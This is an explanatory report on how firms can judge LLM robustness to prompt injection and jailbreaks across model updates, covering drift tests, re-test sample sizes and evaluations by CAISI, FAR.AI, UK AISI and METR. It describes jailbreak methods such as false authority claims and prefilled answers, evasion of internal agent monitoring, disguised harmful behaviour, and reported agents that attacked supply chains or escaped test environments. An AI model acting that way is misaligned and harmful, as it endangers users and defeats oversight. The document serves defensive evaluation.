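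Anthropic released Fable 5.1 under a new name, so customers who had pinned Fable 5 weren't switched to it without their knowledge. But a customer who upgraded because they assumed newer models are safer would have become more exposed to jailbreaks that use persuasion. The firm with the email assistant can't tell from these results whether prompt injection also became easier.

*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), which compared successive releases in four model families, also found changes in both directions. Attack success rose by 8% for GPT models and 10% for Claude models, and fell by 7% for Pixtral and 5% for Qwen. The GPT increase came from prompts that included images, while success with text alone fell slightly, so a buyer whose assistant reads only text would have drawn the wrong conclusion from the overall GPT figure.

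### Detecting a silent change

A single changed answer is weak evidence that a model has changed, because models often answer the same question differently. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a security check the next. The paper suggests that the provider changed its systems without announcing it, but chance could also explain the failure.

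A more reliable method is to compare many answers. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) treats this as a statistical question about whether two sets of answers could have come from the same model. A buyer could apply it as follows:

1. When buying the model, send it a fixed set of prompts many times and save the answers as a reference.
2. Later, send the same prompts with the same settings.
3. Calculate how much the two sets of answers differ.
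4. Check how often a difference that large would arise by chance if the model were the same.

Chen and colleagues found that 27% of GPT-3.5's answers to an opinion survey changed between March and June. This was far more than chance variation, since only 2.8% of answers differed when they ran the March version twice, and 7.0% when they ran the June version twice.

Buyers can detect smaller changes if the provider also returns the probability the model gave to each possible next word or word fragment. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) request just one word or fragment at a time and track the average probabilities over time. Their test can detect a single step of further training and costs about a thousandth as much as earlier methods, so a firm could run it continuously.

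A provider that sends only some requests to a cheaper model is harder to catch, because honest providers also run the same model in slightly different ways. *API-TAIL* (2026) looks for individual answers that would be unusual for the advertised model under any reasonable settings. It was designed to detect substitution in 10% of requests, and did so at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. On 26 honest services, it raised a false alarm at most 6.9% of the time. A dishonest provider could still recognise the test prompts and answer them with the advertised model, as *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) warns.

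The risk is greater with unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) checked three of them on maths, science and jailbreak prompts, and found answers that differed statistically from those of the official models. A firm that buys through such a reseller can't assume that the official model's attack test results apply.

None of these methods shows whether robustness rose or fell. An update that makes summaries shorter could trigger an alarm without affecting how the model handles hostile emails. *RADE* (2026) proposes measuring the share of requests for which two versions produce different outcomes, such as answering or refusing. But suppose the old version follows the instructions in 10 of 1,000 hostile emails, and the new version resists those but follows the instructions in 10 others. The outcome has changed for 2% of the emails, but the attack success rate is still 1%.

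A model may have become less safe even when checks for drift show no change. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained a small reasoning model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. With reasoning on, the model's answers looked normal even when three-quarters of the advice was harmful. With reasoning off, they got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. An overall score across many traits also did not show changes that were obvious in individual traits. An alarm from a drift check is a good reason to run an attack test, but a buyer should run attack tests at other times too.

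### How many attacks a re-test needs

Suppose attacks on the firm's email assistant succeed 1% of the time, and the firm wants to notice if an update doubles that to 2%. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and wants an 80% chance of noticing a real rise. The approximation used earlier to compare two models gives the number of independent attacks needed on each version:

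n ≈ 6.18 × [0.01(1 − 0.01) + 0.02(1 − 0.02)] / (0.02 − 0.01)<sup>2</sup> ≈ 1,820

The firm would expect about 18 successes against the old version and 36 against the new one. It should treat a gap of about 12 or more as a real rise. Larger rises are much easier to notice.

| Rise in attack success rate | Attacks needed per version |
|---|---|
| 1% to 2% | About 1,820 |
| 1% to 3% | About 600 |
| 1% to 5% | About 220 |
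| 2.72% to 8.19%, as from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 | About 210 |

The 220 hostile emails that the firm used to choose its model would therefore be enough to detect a rise to 5%, or one as large as Franco measured, but they would detect a doubling from 1% to 2% only about one time in five.

Running 1,820 emails through a model is easy, especially if a program checks whether the assistant forwarded a planted file, but devising 1,820 independent attacks is much harder. If the firm instead wrote 25 variants of each attack idea, and variants of the same idea produced modestly similar results, it would need about 6,200 emails.

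The firm can use fewer emails if it gives both versions the same ones and looks only at those where the outcomes differ. In the best case, where the new version obeys every email the old one did and some more, about 670 emails would be enough. The reduction is smaller if the new version resists some emails that the old one obeyed.

Testers should run the attacks on both versions at about the same time and with the same settings, so that other changes don't affect the comparison. To do this, they need access to the old version after the new one becomes available. A saved result from the original purchase is a weaker substitute, because the provider may have changed its filters since then.

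Frequent testing also produces false alarms. A firm that re-tests every month with a 5% false-alarm rate has about a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. When a test suggests that attacks are succeeding more often, the firm should first repeat it with new attacks. Meanwhile, it could make the assistant ask for approval before sending anything outside the firm.

### Notice, re-testing, pinning and self-hosting

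Notice clauses cost little, but a clause like GSA's requires a vendor to report only the problems it finds. Google's and Microsoft's two-week notices cover new model versions, so a buyer that relies on a provider's filters should also ask for notice when the filters change.

The buyer also needs to decide in advance what will trigger a re-test. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues that model updates should count as security events, especially when an application can use tools or read private data. It also recommends checks when an organisation adds documents to the collection its model searches. For the email assistant, sensible triggers would be a new model version, a changed filter, an alarm from one of the detection methods, or permission to use a new tool. *RADE* recommends testing each update on both a permanent set of cases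 and a fresh one. The permanent set can show whether an update has weakened protection, and the fresh set makes it harder for a vendor to do well by training on old attacks.

Pinning gives the firm time to run these tests before it switches. If a new version does worse, the firm can stay on the old one for a while. A customer worried about Fable 5.1's weakness to persuasion could have kept Fable 5, which Anthropic won't retire before June 2027. Microsoft advises customers to keep an inventory of their models that lists each one's upgrade setting, retirement stage and owner. An inventory helps because an automatic upgrade can replace a carefully chosen model if nobody remembers the setting.

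But pinning also delays security improvements. *JailMeter* (2026) tried 11 jailbreak methods on 12 Llama and GPT models and found that newer models generally resisted them better, especially within the same family. The injections collected in the Arena also worked much less often on Gemini 3 Pro than on the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. A firm that had pinned the older model to keep its test results valid would have remained more vulnerable to those injections.

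The best policy for most buyers is probably to pin the current version, test each new one soon after release, and switch if it does at least as well. A firm without the staff to do this may be better off with automatic upgrades. Updates sometimes reduce robustness, but an old model that nobody re-tests also becomes riskier over time.

Self-hosting gives the most control, because the buyer can fix the weights, precision, instructions and software. When Zahran and colleagues fixed the date and everything else, the models they tested reproduced their answers exactly. A downloaded model can still give different results, though, because none of the eleven widely used evaluation tools they examined fixes the date by default, and the buyer may have to update its serving software for security reasons. The buyer also needs test results from its own setup, since a developer's hosted version may behave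 differently from the downloaded weights. It gets improved filters only if it installs them.

A test result goes out of date even if the model never changes, because attackers find new methods, as CAISI did against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A buyer with a frozen model should therefore still re-test it on a fixed schedule, perhaps every quarter, and include attacks researchers have published since the last test.

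## What independent evaluators can tell a buyer

When the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, it published no results on how well the model resisted hijacking or jailbreaks. CAISI tested for both within weeks, and its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) is a good example of what a government laboratory can offer a buyer.

Outside testing also helped buyers check the claims Z.ai did make. The company placed GLM-5.2's coding ability roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On a private programming test that CAISI wrote, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, against 61% for Opus 4.8.

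### How CAISI tried to hijack GLM-5.2

CAISI had each model run a simulated office with email, a calendar and documents, which is close to the job of the firm's email assistant. It then tried to make the model carry out one of four harmful tasks by placing an attack in an email, a calendar event or a document, which gave twelve combinations of task and route. The attack success rate was the share of scenarios in which the attacker hijacked the model.

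CAISI began with 31 attacks that anyone can find online. For each model and each combination, it first tried them on practice cases, as a real attacker would, then measured the one that worked best on fresh cases.

The fresh cases matter because the best of many attacks may have come out ahead by luck. Suppose all 31 attacks were equally weak, each with a 5% chance of working on any case, and CAISI tried each on 20 practice cases. The most successful attack would usually work at least three times, giving it an apparent success rate of at least 15%. On fresh cases, its rate would fall to about 5%.

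None of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. This is encouraging but not very strong evidence of robustness, as CAISI's earlier tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed.

CAISI therefore also ran an automated search that developed new attacks for each model. It recorded how the success rate of the best attack found so far rose as the search tried more candidates, and repeated the search five times per model because a single search could find a strong attack by chance. GLM-5.2 withstood more candidate attacks than the other open-weight models in the comparison, which included Kimi K2.6 and a DeepSeek V4 model, but fewer than the closed US models.

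A buyer can learn more from this kind of curve than from a single success rate. Attacks on two models might both eventually succeed half the time, but take ten candidates against the first and several hundred against the second. A firm that expects only mass-produced attacks could accept either model, but a firm with a determined attacker would want the second.

CAISI's jailbreak results depended on how it worded the requests. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even under the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building a working exploit and weren't framed as malicious. A security company that builds exploits to test its clients' systems might count that in the model's favour.

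### Which buyers can use the result

The adaptive search covered only one harmful task and one route of entry, and a search using a different task might have ranked the models differently. Given this uncertainty, CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 is "probably" more robust against hijacking than other open-weight models.

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and ran them on its own cloud servers. It used a compressed version, apparently the same one Z.ai offers to customers, and checked its set-up by reproducing two of Z.ai's capability scores. It didn't test Z.ai's service or any other company's, and it warns that security results could differ there. The assessment therefore applies to a firm that plans to run the model itself. A firm that rents the model from a hosting company would need to repeat the test on that service.

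CAISI tested the US models with their developers' system-level safeguards and the open-weight models with none added. That is a fair comparison for a buyer choosing between a hosted Claude model and GLM-5.2 without added safeguards. It doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the weights and how much from the safeguards, so a buyer that adds a good filter of its own might close part of the gap.

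A contractor that has removed some of GLM-5.2's refusals is selling a model that CAISI never tested, so the buyer should ask whether the weights match the published ones.

### Assessments that leave robustness out

Buyers can easily mistake a test of how well a model attacks other systems for a test of how well it resists attack, because both may be labelled "security". The table shows what several assessments of Chinese models found about robustness.

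| Model and date | Tester | Hijacking result | Jailbreak result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1-0528, September 2025 | CAISI | 12 times as likely as US models to follow planted instructions | Answered 94% of malicious requests, against 8% for US models |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | CAISI | None | None |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | CAISI | None | None |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | FAR.AI | None | 98% to 100% success, depending on the subject |
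| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | CAISI | No public attack worked; adaptive attacks needed fewer tries than on closed US models | Refused most malicious hacking requests, even with a public jailbreak |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | CAISI and the UK institute | None | None |

The DeepSeek figures come from NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models CAISI tested, but V3.1 was the most capable. A buyer that chose V3.1 for its capability would therefore have got a model even easier to hijack than the headline figure suggested.

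A buyer should also look for the absolute rates before using a ratio like "twelve times" in a calculation. If attacks on the US models succeeded 0.5% of the time, the DeepSeek rate would be 6%, and the difference would cost the firm with the email assistant about $22,000 a year under the earlier illustrative assumptions. If the US rate were 5%, the difference would cost about $220,000 a year.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American test, measured only the model's ability to hack. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable US models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks, but the testers didn't try to hijack it or use a jailbreak. The firm with the email assistant therefore couldn't use this test to judge how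 the model would handle hostile emails.

Even a careful evaluator's scores can vary between reports. In the Kimi K3 assessment, GLM-5.2 scored 24% on a test of building exploits. It had scored 21.4% on the same benchmark in CAISI's own report earlier that month. The difference is too small to change a purchase, but it is a reason not to rank models on a gap of two or three points.

CAISI's (2026) evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro covered capability and cost. Ten days later, FAR.AI published its attacks on the same model in *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026). FAR.AI first asked the model directly for help with weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism, and it refused every time, so a vendor that ran only this test could have reported a perfect score.

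They then tried three jailbreaks through DeepSeek's official service:

| Attack | Attacker's time | Access needed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak already public for an older DeepSeek model | About 15 minutes | The user's message | 100% |
| A false claim of special authority | About 45 minutes | The user's message and the developer's instructions | 99.6% |
| Words placed at the start of the model's answer | About 150 minutes | Both of those and the start of the answer | 99.6% |

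The access column matters to the car dealer with a public chatbot because the dealer controls the developer's instructions and the start of each answer. A customer typing into the chat box could therefore use only the public jailbreak, but that jailbreak worked every time and took the least effort. Struppek and colleagues didn't test hidden instructions, so the firm with the email assistant needs other evidence. There is some in CAISI's GLM-5.2 report, which used a DeepSeek V4 model for comparison in its hijacking tests.

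### What the UK institute publishes and what it passes on

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has attacked many leading closed models with their developers' help. According to its *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*, it keeps its methods confidential to prevent manipulation and aims to release only "a select portion" of its results. techUK (2024) noted that the institute didn't intend its evaluations to label models "safe" or "unsafe".

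The institute's first results, in May 2024, covered five models identified only by colour. Tech.eu pointed out in *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) that readers couldn't tell which models these were or whether the institute had tested the latest versions. A buyer couldn't use results like these to choose a product.

UK AISI now names models more often, mainly when it writes about what they can do. It found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on narrow hacking tasks. In September 2026, it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains in simulations, more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Buyers should care about that, but the model misbehaved without anyone attacking it, so this result doesn't measure adversarial robustness.

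The institute has been more general about resistance to jailbreaks. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 found that testers could bypass the safeguards of every system they tried, and that protection varied between companies, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025). Davies's *State of Jailbreaks* describes some models that took ten minutes to jailbreak and others, six months later, that took seven hours. It also found that capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance. A buyer can infer that developers who invest in safeguards make their models harder to jailbreak.

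Developers learn much more than buyers from independent evaluations. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how the two institutes found jailbreaks tailored to its defences, including some that worked across many requests. The institutes also built a system that repeatedly refined a weak jailbreak until it was strong. Anthropic used the findings to improve its filters.

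OpenAI also gave both institutes access. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* quotes the UK institute's two aims, helping governments understand AI's risks and helping developers strengthen their systems. Informing customers is not one of them. The work gives customers better-protected models, but no figures for comparing Anthropic and OpenAI.

The institute has reason to keep working jailbreaks secret, since attackers could copy them, but less reason to withhold success rates, which reveal little about how an attack works. It has helped publish rates for named models through research partnerships, including the Arena and the larger competition before it. For a buyer, these competitions are the most useful robustness evidence that the institute has supported. Zou, Lin and colleagues report in *Security challenges in AI agent deployment* that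 nearly all the agents in the earlier competition could be made to break most of the rules within 10 to 100 attempts.

### Assessors inside the companies

Since October 2026, some outside evaluators have had far more access to developers than any customer gets. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it would give employee-like access to six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and likened them to resident bank examiners. OpenAI then announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each working within an agreed scope.

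Under a US initiative, six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The initiative puts into practice the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month after the auditor deadline.

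Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, whether or not the provider agrees, to check compliance or investigate systemic risks. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale or fine its provider.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who may withhold material | What buyers can expect on robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | METR has said it takes no fee from developers for evaluations | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto a report | Public reports, so far on other subjects |
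| Four assessors at OpenAI | Buyers should ask each assessor | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays | Results only if they fall within an assessor's scope |
| Auditors under the accord | The developers, who hire them | Depends on the contract between auditor and developer | No public results among the announced deadlines |
| European Commission | Public funds | The Commission, which must protect trade secrets | News of a restriction or fine, but no right to see test results |

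Independent evaluators' reports from inside the companies have mostly concerned whether developers can control and oversee their own models. Two reports by METR, for example, would not help a firm choose a model to handle its email. In October, METR published *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), which describes ways for an agent to avoid OpenAI's internal monitoring. In November, it estimated how fast Anthropic's models were improving, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

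The Commission's first planned cases also concern containment. Reuters reported on 4 December that the Commission may soon open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI over agents that escaped test environments and broke into other systems. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the US framework, which measures whether models can hack, as the Kimi K3 test did.

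This access could still help buyers eventually. An assessor at OpenAI can see which attacks the company left out of a system card and how many attempts its red team made, which outsiders usually can't learn. Large customers could ask developers to include prompt injection in an assessor's scope and to let the assessor publish the attack success rate. A developer that agreed would reveal little confidential information, and its figures would be much more credible.

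### Scorecards that grade many models

A buyer with little time can look up a grade instead. *Announcing RiskRubric.ai* (Sima, 2025) introduced a scorecard from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry nonprofit. At its launch in August 2025, the scorecard graded more than 40 models from A to F, with monthly updates. Each grade combines transparency, reliability, security, privacy, safety and reputation.

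The main advantage of these ratings is that they cover many models. A buyer considering a less well-known model may find a grade for it even when no government has tested it. The core ratings are free, and a company can download a report card to show its auditors that it checked.

However, an overall grade can hide a serious weakness. If the six parts counted equally, a model with 90 out of 100 on five of them and 40 on security would average about 82. The security part itself combines prompt injections, jailbreaks and hostile code. A buyer that uses the model to read email needs only the prompt injection result, and good results on the other two could mislead it.

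The tests are also small for this purpose. Sima mentions more than 200 adversarial prompts per model. If a third of 200 were prompt injections and none worked, the true success rate could still be as high as about 4.4%, nearly nine times the best rate in the Arena. A buyer could reasonably drop a model over a very poor security grade, but shouldn't use the grades to choose between a B and an A without seeing the test logs, which had not yet been released at launch.

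Many scorecards also come from companies that sell security testing or protection, such as Gray Swan. These companies benefit when buyers worry about attacks, but that alone gives them no reason to favour one model over another. Payment from a developer might give them one, so buyers should ask whether developers pay for ratings or can fix failures before the ratings are published.

NIST has started a programme that could avoid some of these problems. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes standardised, independent evaluations on data that developers haven't seen. If NIST included hijacking attacks, developers couldn't simply train on them in advance.

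### National interest and the choice of models

Judging by NIST's list of CAISI's publications, every assessment of a named model published under the CAISI name covers a Chinese model. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese models. When the DeepSeek results came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said they showed that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) quoted a similar reaction, that the evaluation confirmed long-standing warnings about Chinese models.

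NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which uses CAISI's new name, lists the centre's formal duties, including evaluating "adversary" systems and ensuring US dominance of international standards. Given these duties, a buyer in Europe or Asia could fairly wonder whether the centre would publish a result that embarrassed an American company.

But CAISI's findings haven't always suited that purpose. It found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than a comparable US model on five of seven benchmarks, and it credited GLM-5.2 with resisting hijacking. It also committed to its benchmarks before seeing DeepSeek V4's results, which limits its ability to pick unflattering ones. FAR.AI, which isn't part of any government, found DeepSeek's safeguards at least as weak as CAISI had.

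Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that when Anthropic tested Z.ai's GLM-5.3, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic sells a competing product and chose both the attacks and the comparison, so a buyer should treat these figures as a vendor's claims rather than independent evidence.

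CAISI's choice of models to test is probably a bigger problem for buyers than bias in how it tests them. Most American firms are choosing between American models, but CAISI's assessments include those models only as a baseline for a Chinese one, and often report their results as a group. The Arena is much more helpful to a firm deciding between Claude and GPT.

### Access, delay and realism

Governments can test open-weight models without the developer's permission, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, but CAISI and UK AISI rely on voluntary agreements for deep access to closed models. If an evaluator published a damaging attack success rate, the developer might cooperate less next time. This may be one reason the institutes say so little about named closed models.

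Outsiders can avoid this dependence by attacking the service that customers use, as FAR.AI did with DeepSeek. This tests what a customer would buy, but in less depth, because outsiders can't see the filters or switch them off one at a time. The Commission is in a stronger position than any of them because it doesn't need consent, but it works for regulators rather than buyers.

Results can also take weeks to appear. CAISI (2026) finished its GLM-5.2 assessment on 8 July and published it on 17 July, 31 days after the model's release. Its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking appeared 36 days after release and covered only capability, censorship and adoption. The Kimi K3 results appeared after a week, but the way the model was hosted limited the testers to a few hacking tests.

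A month is quick compared with most corporate purchases, but developers also release new models quickly. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 only 28 days after CAISI published its results on GLM-5.2, and CAISI's 17 September assessment of the new model concentrated on its hacking ability. A firm that runs its own models has an advantage because it can keep using GLM-5.2, which CAISI has tested for hijacking, until someone tests GLM-5.3 for hijacking too.

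Evaluators also can't reproduce each buyer's system. CAISI used invented emails and a ready-made agent from Inspect, a publicly available testing framework, whereas a firm's assistant will have different instructions, tools and limits. Such differences can matter more than the gap between two models, as the *INFUSE* test of security instructions showed. CAISI's ranking is therefore likely to be more useful to a firm than its exact rates.

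Federal agencies may get closer to a realistic test through CAISI's agreement with GSA. A private firm could copy CAISI's method in a test mailbox, with its own prompt, tools and filters in place. Trying each of 31 public attacks once for every combination of four harmful tasks and three routes of entry takes 372 runs per model. The firm would repeat the runs on several practice cases, keep the most effective attack for each combination and test it on new cases. A program could do most of this overnight.
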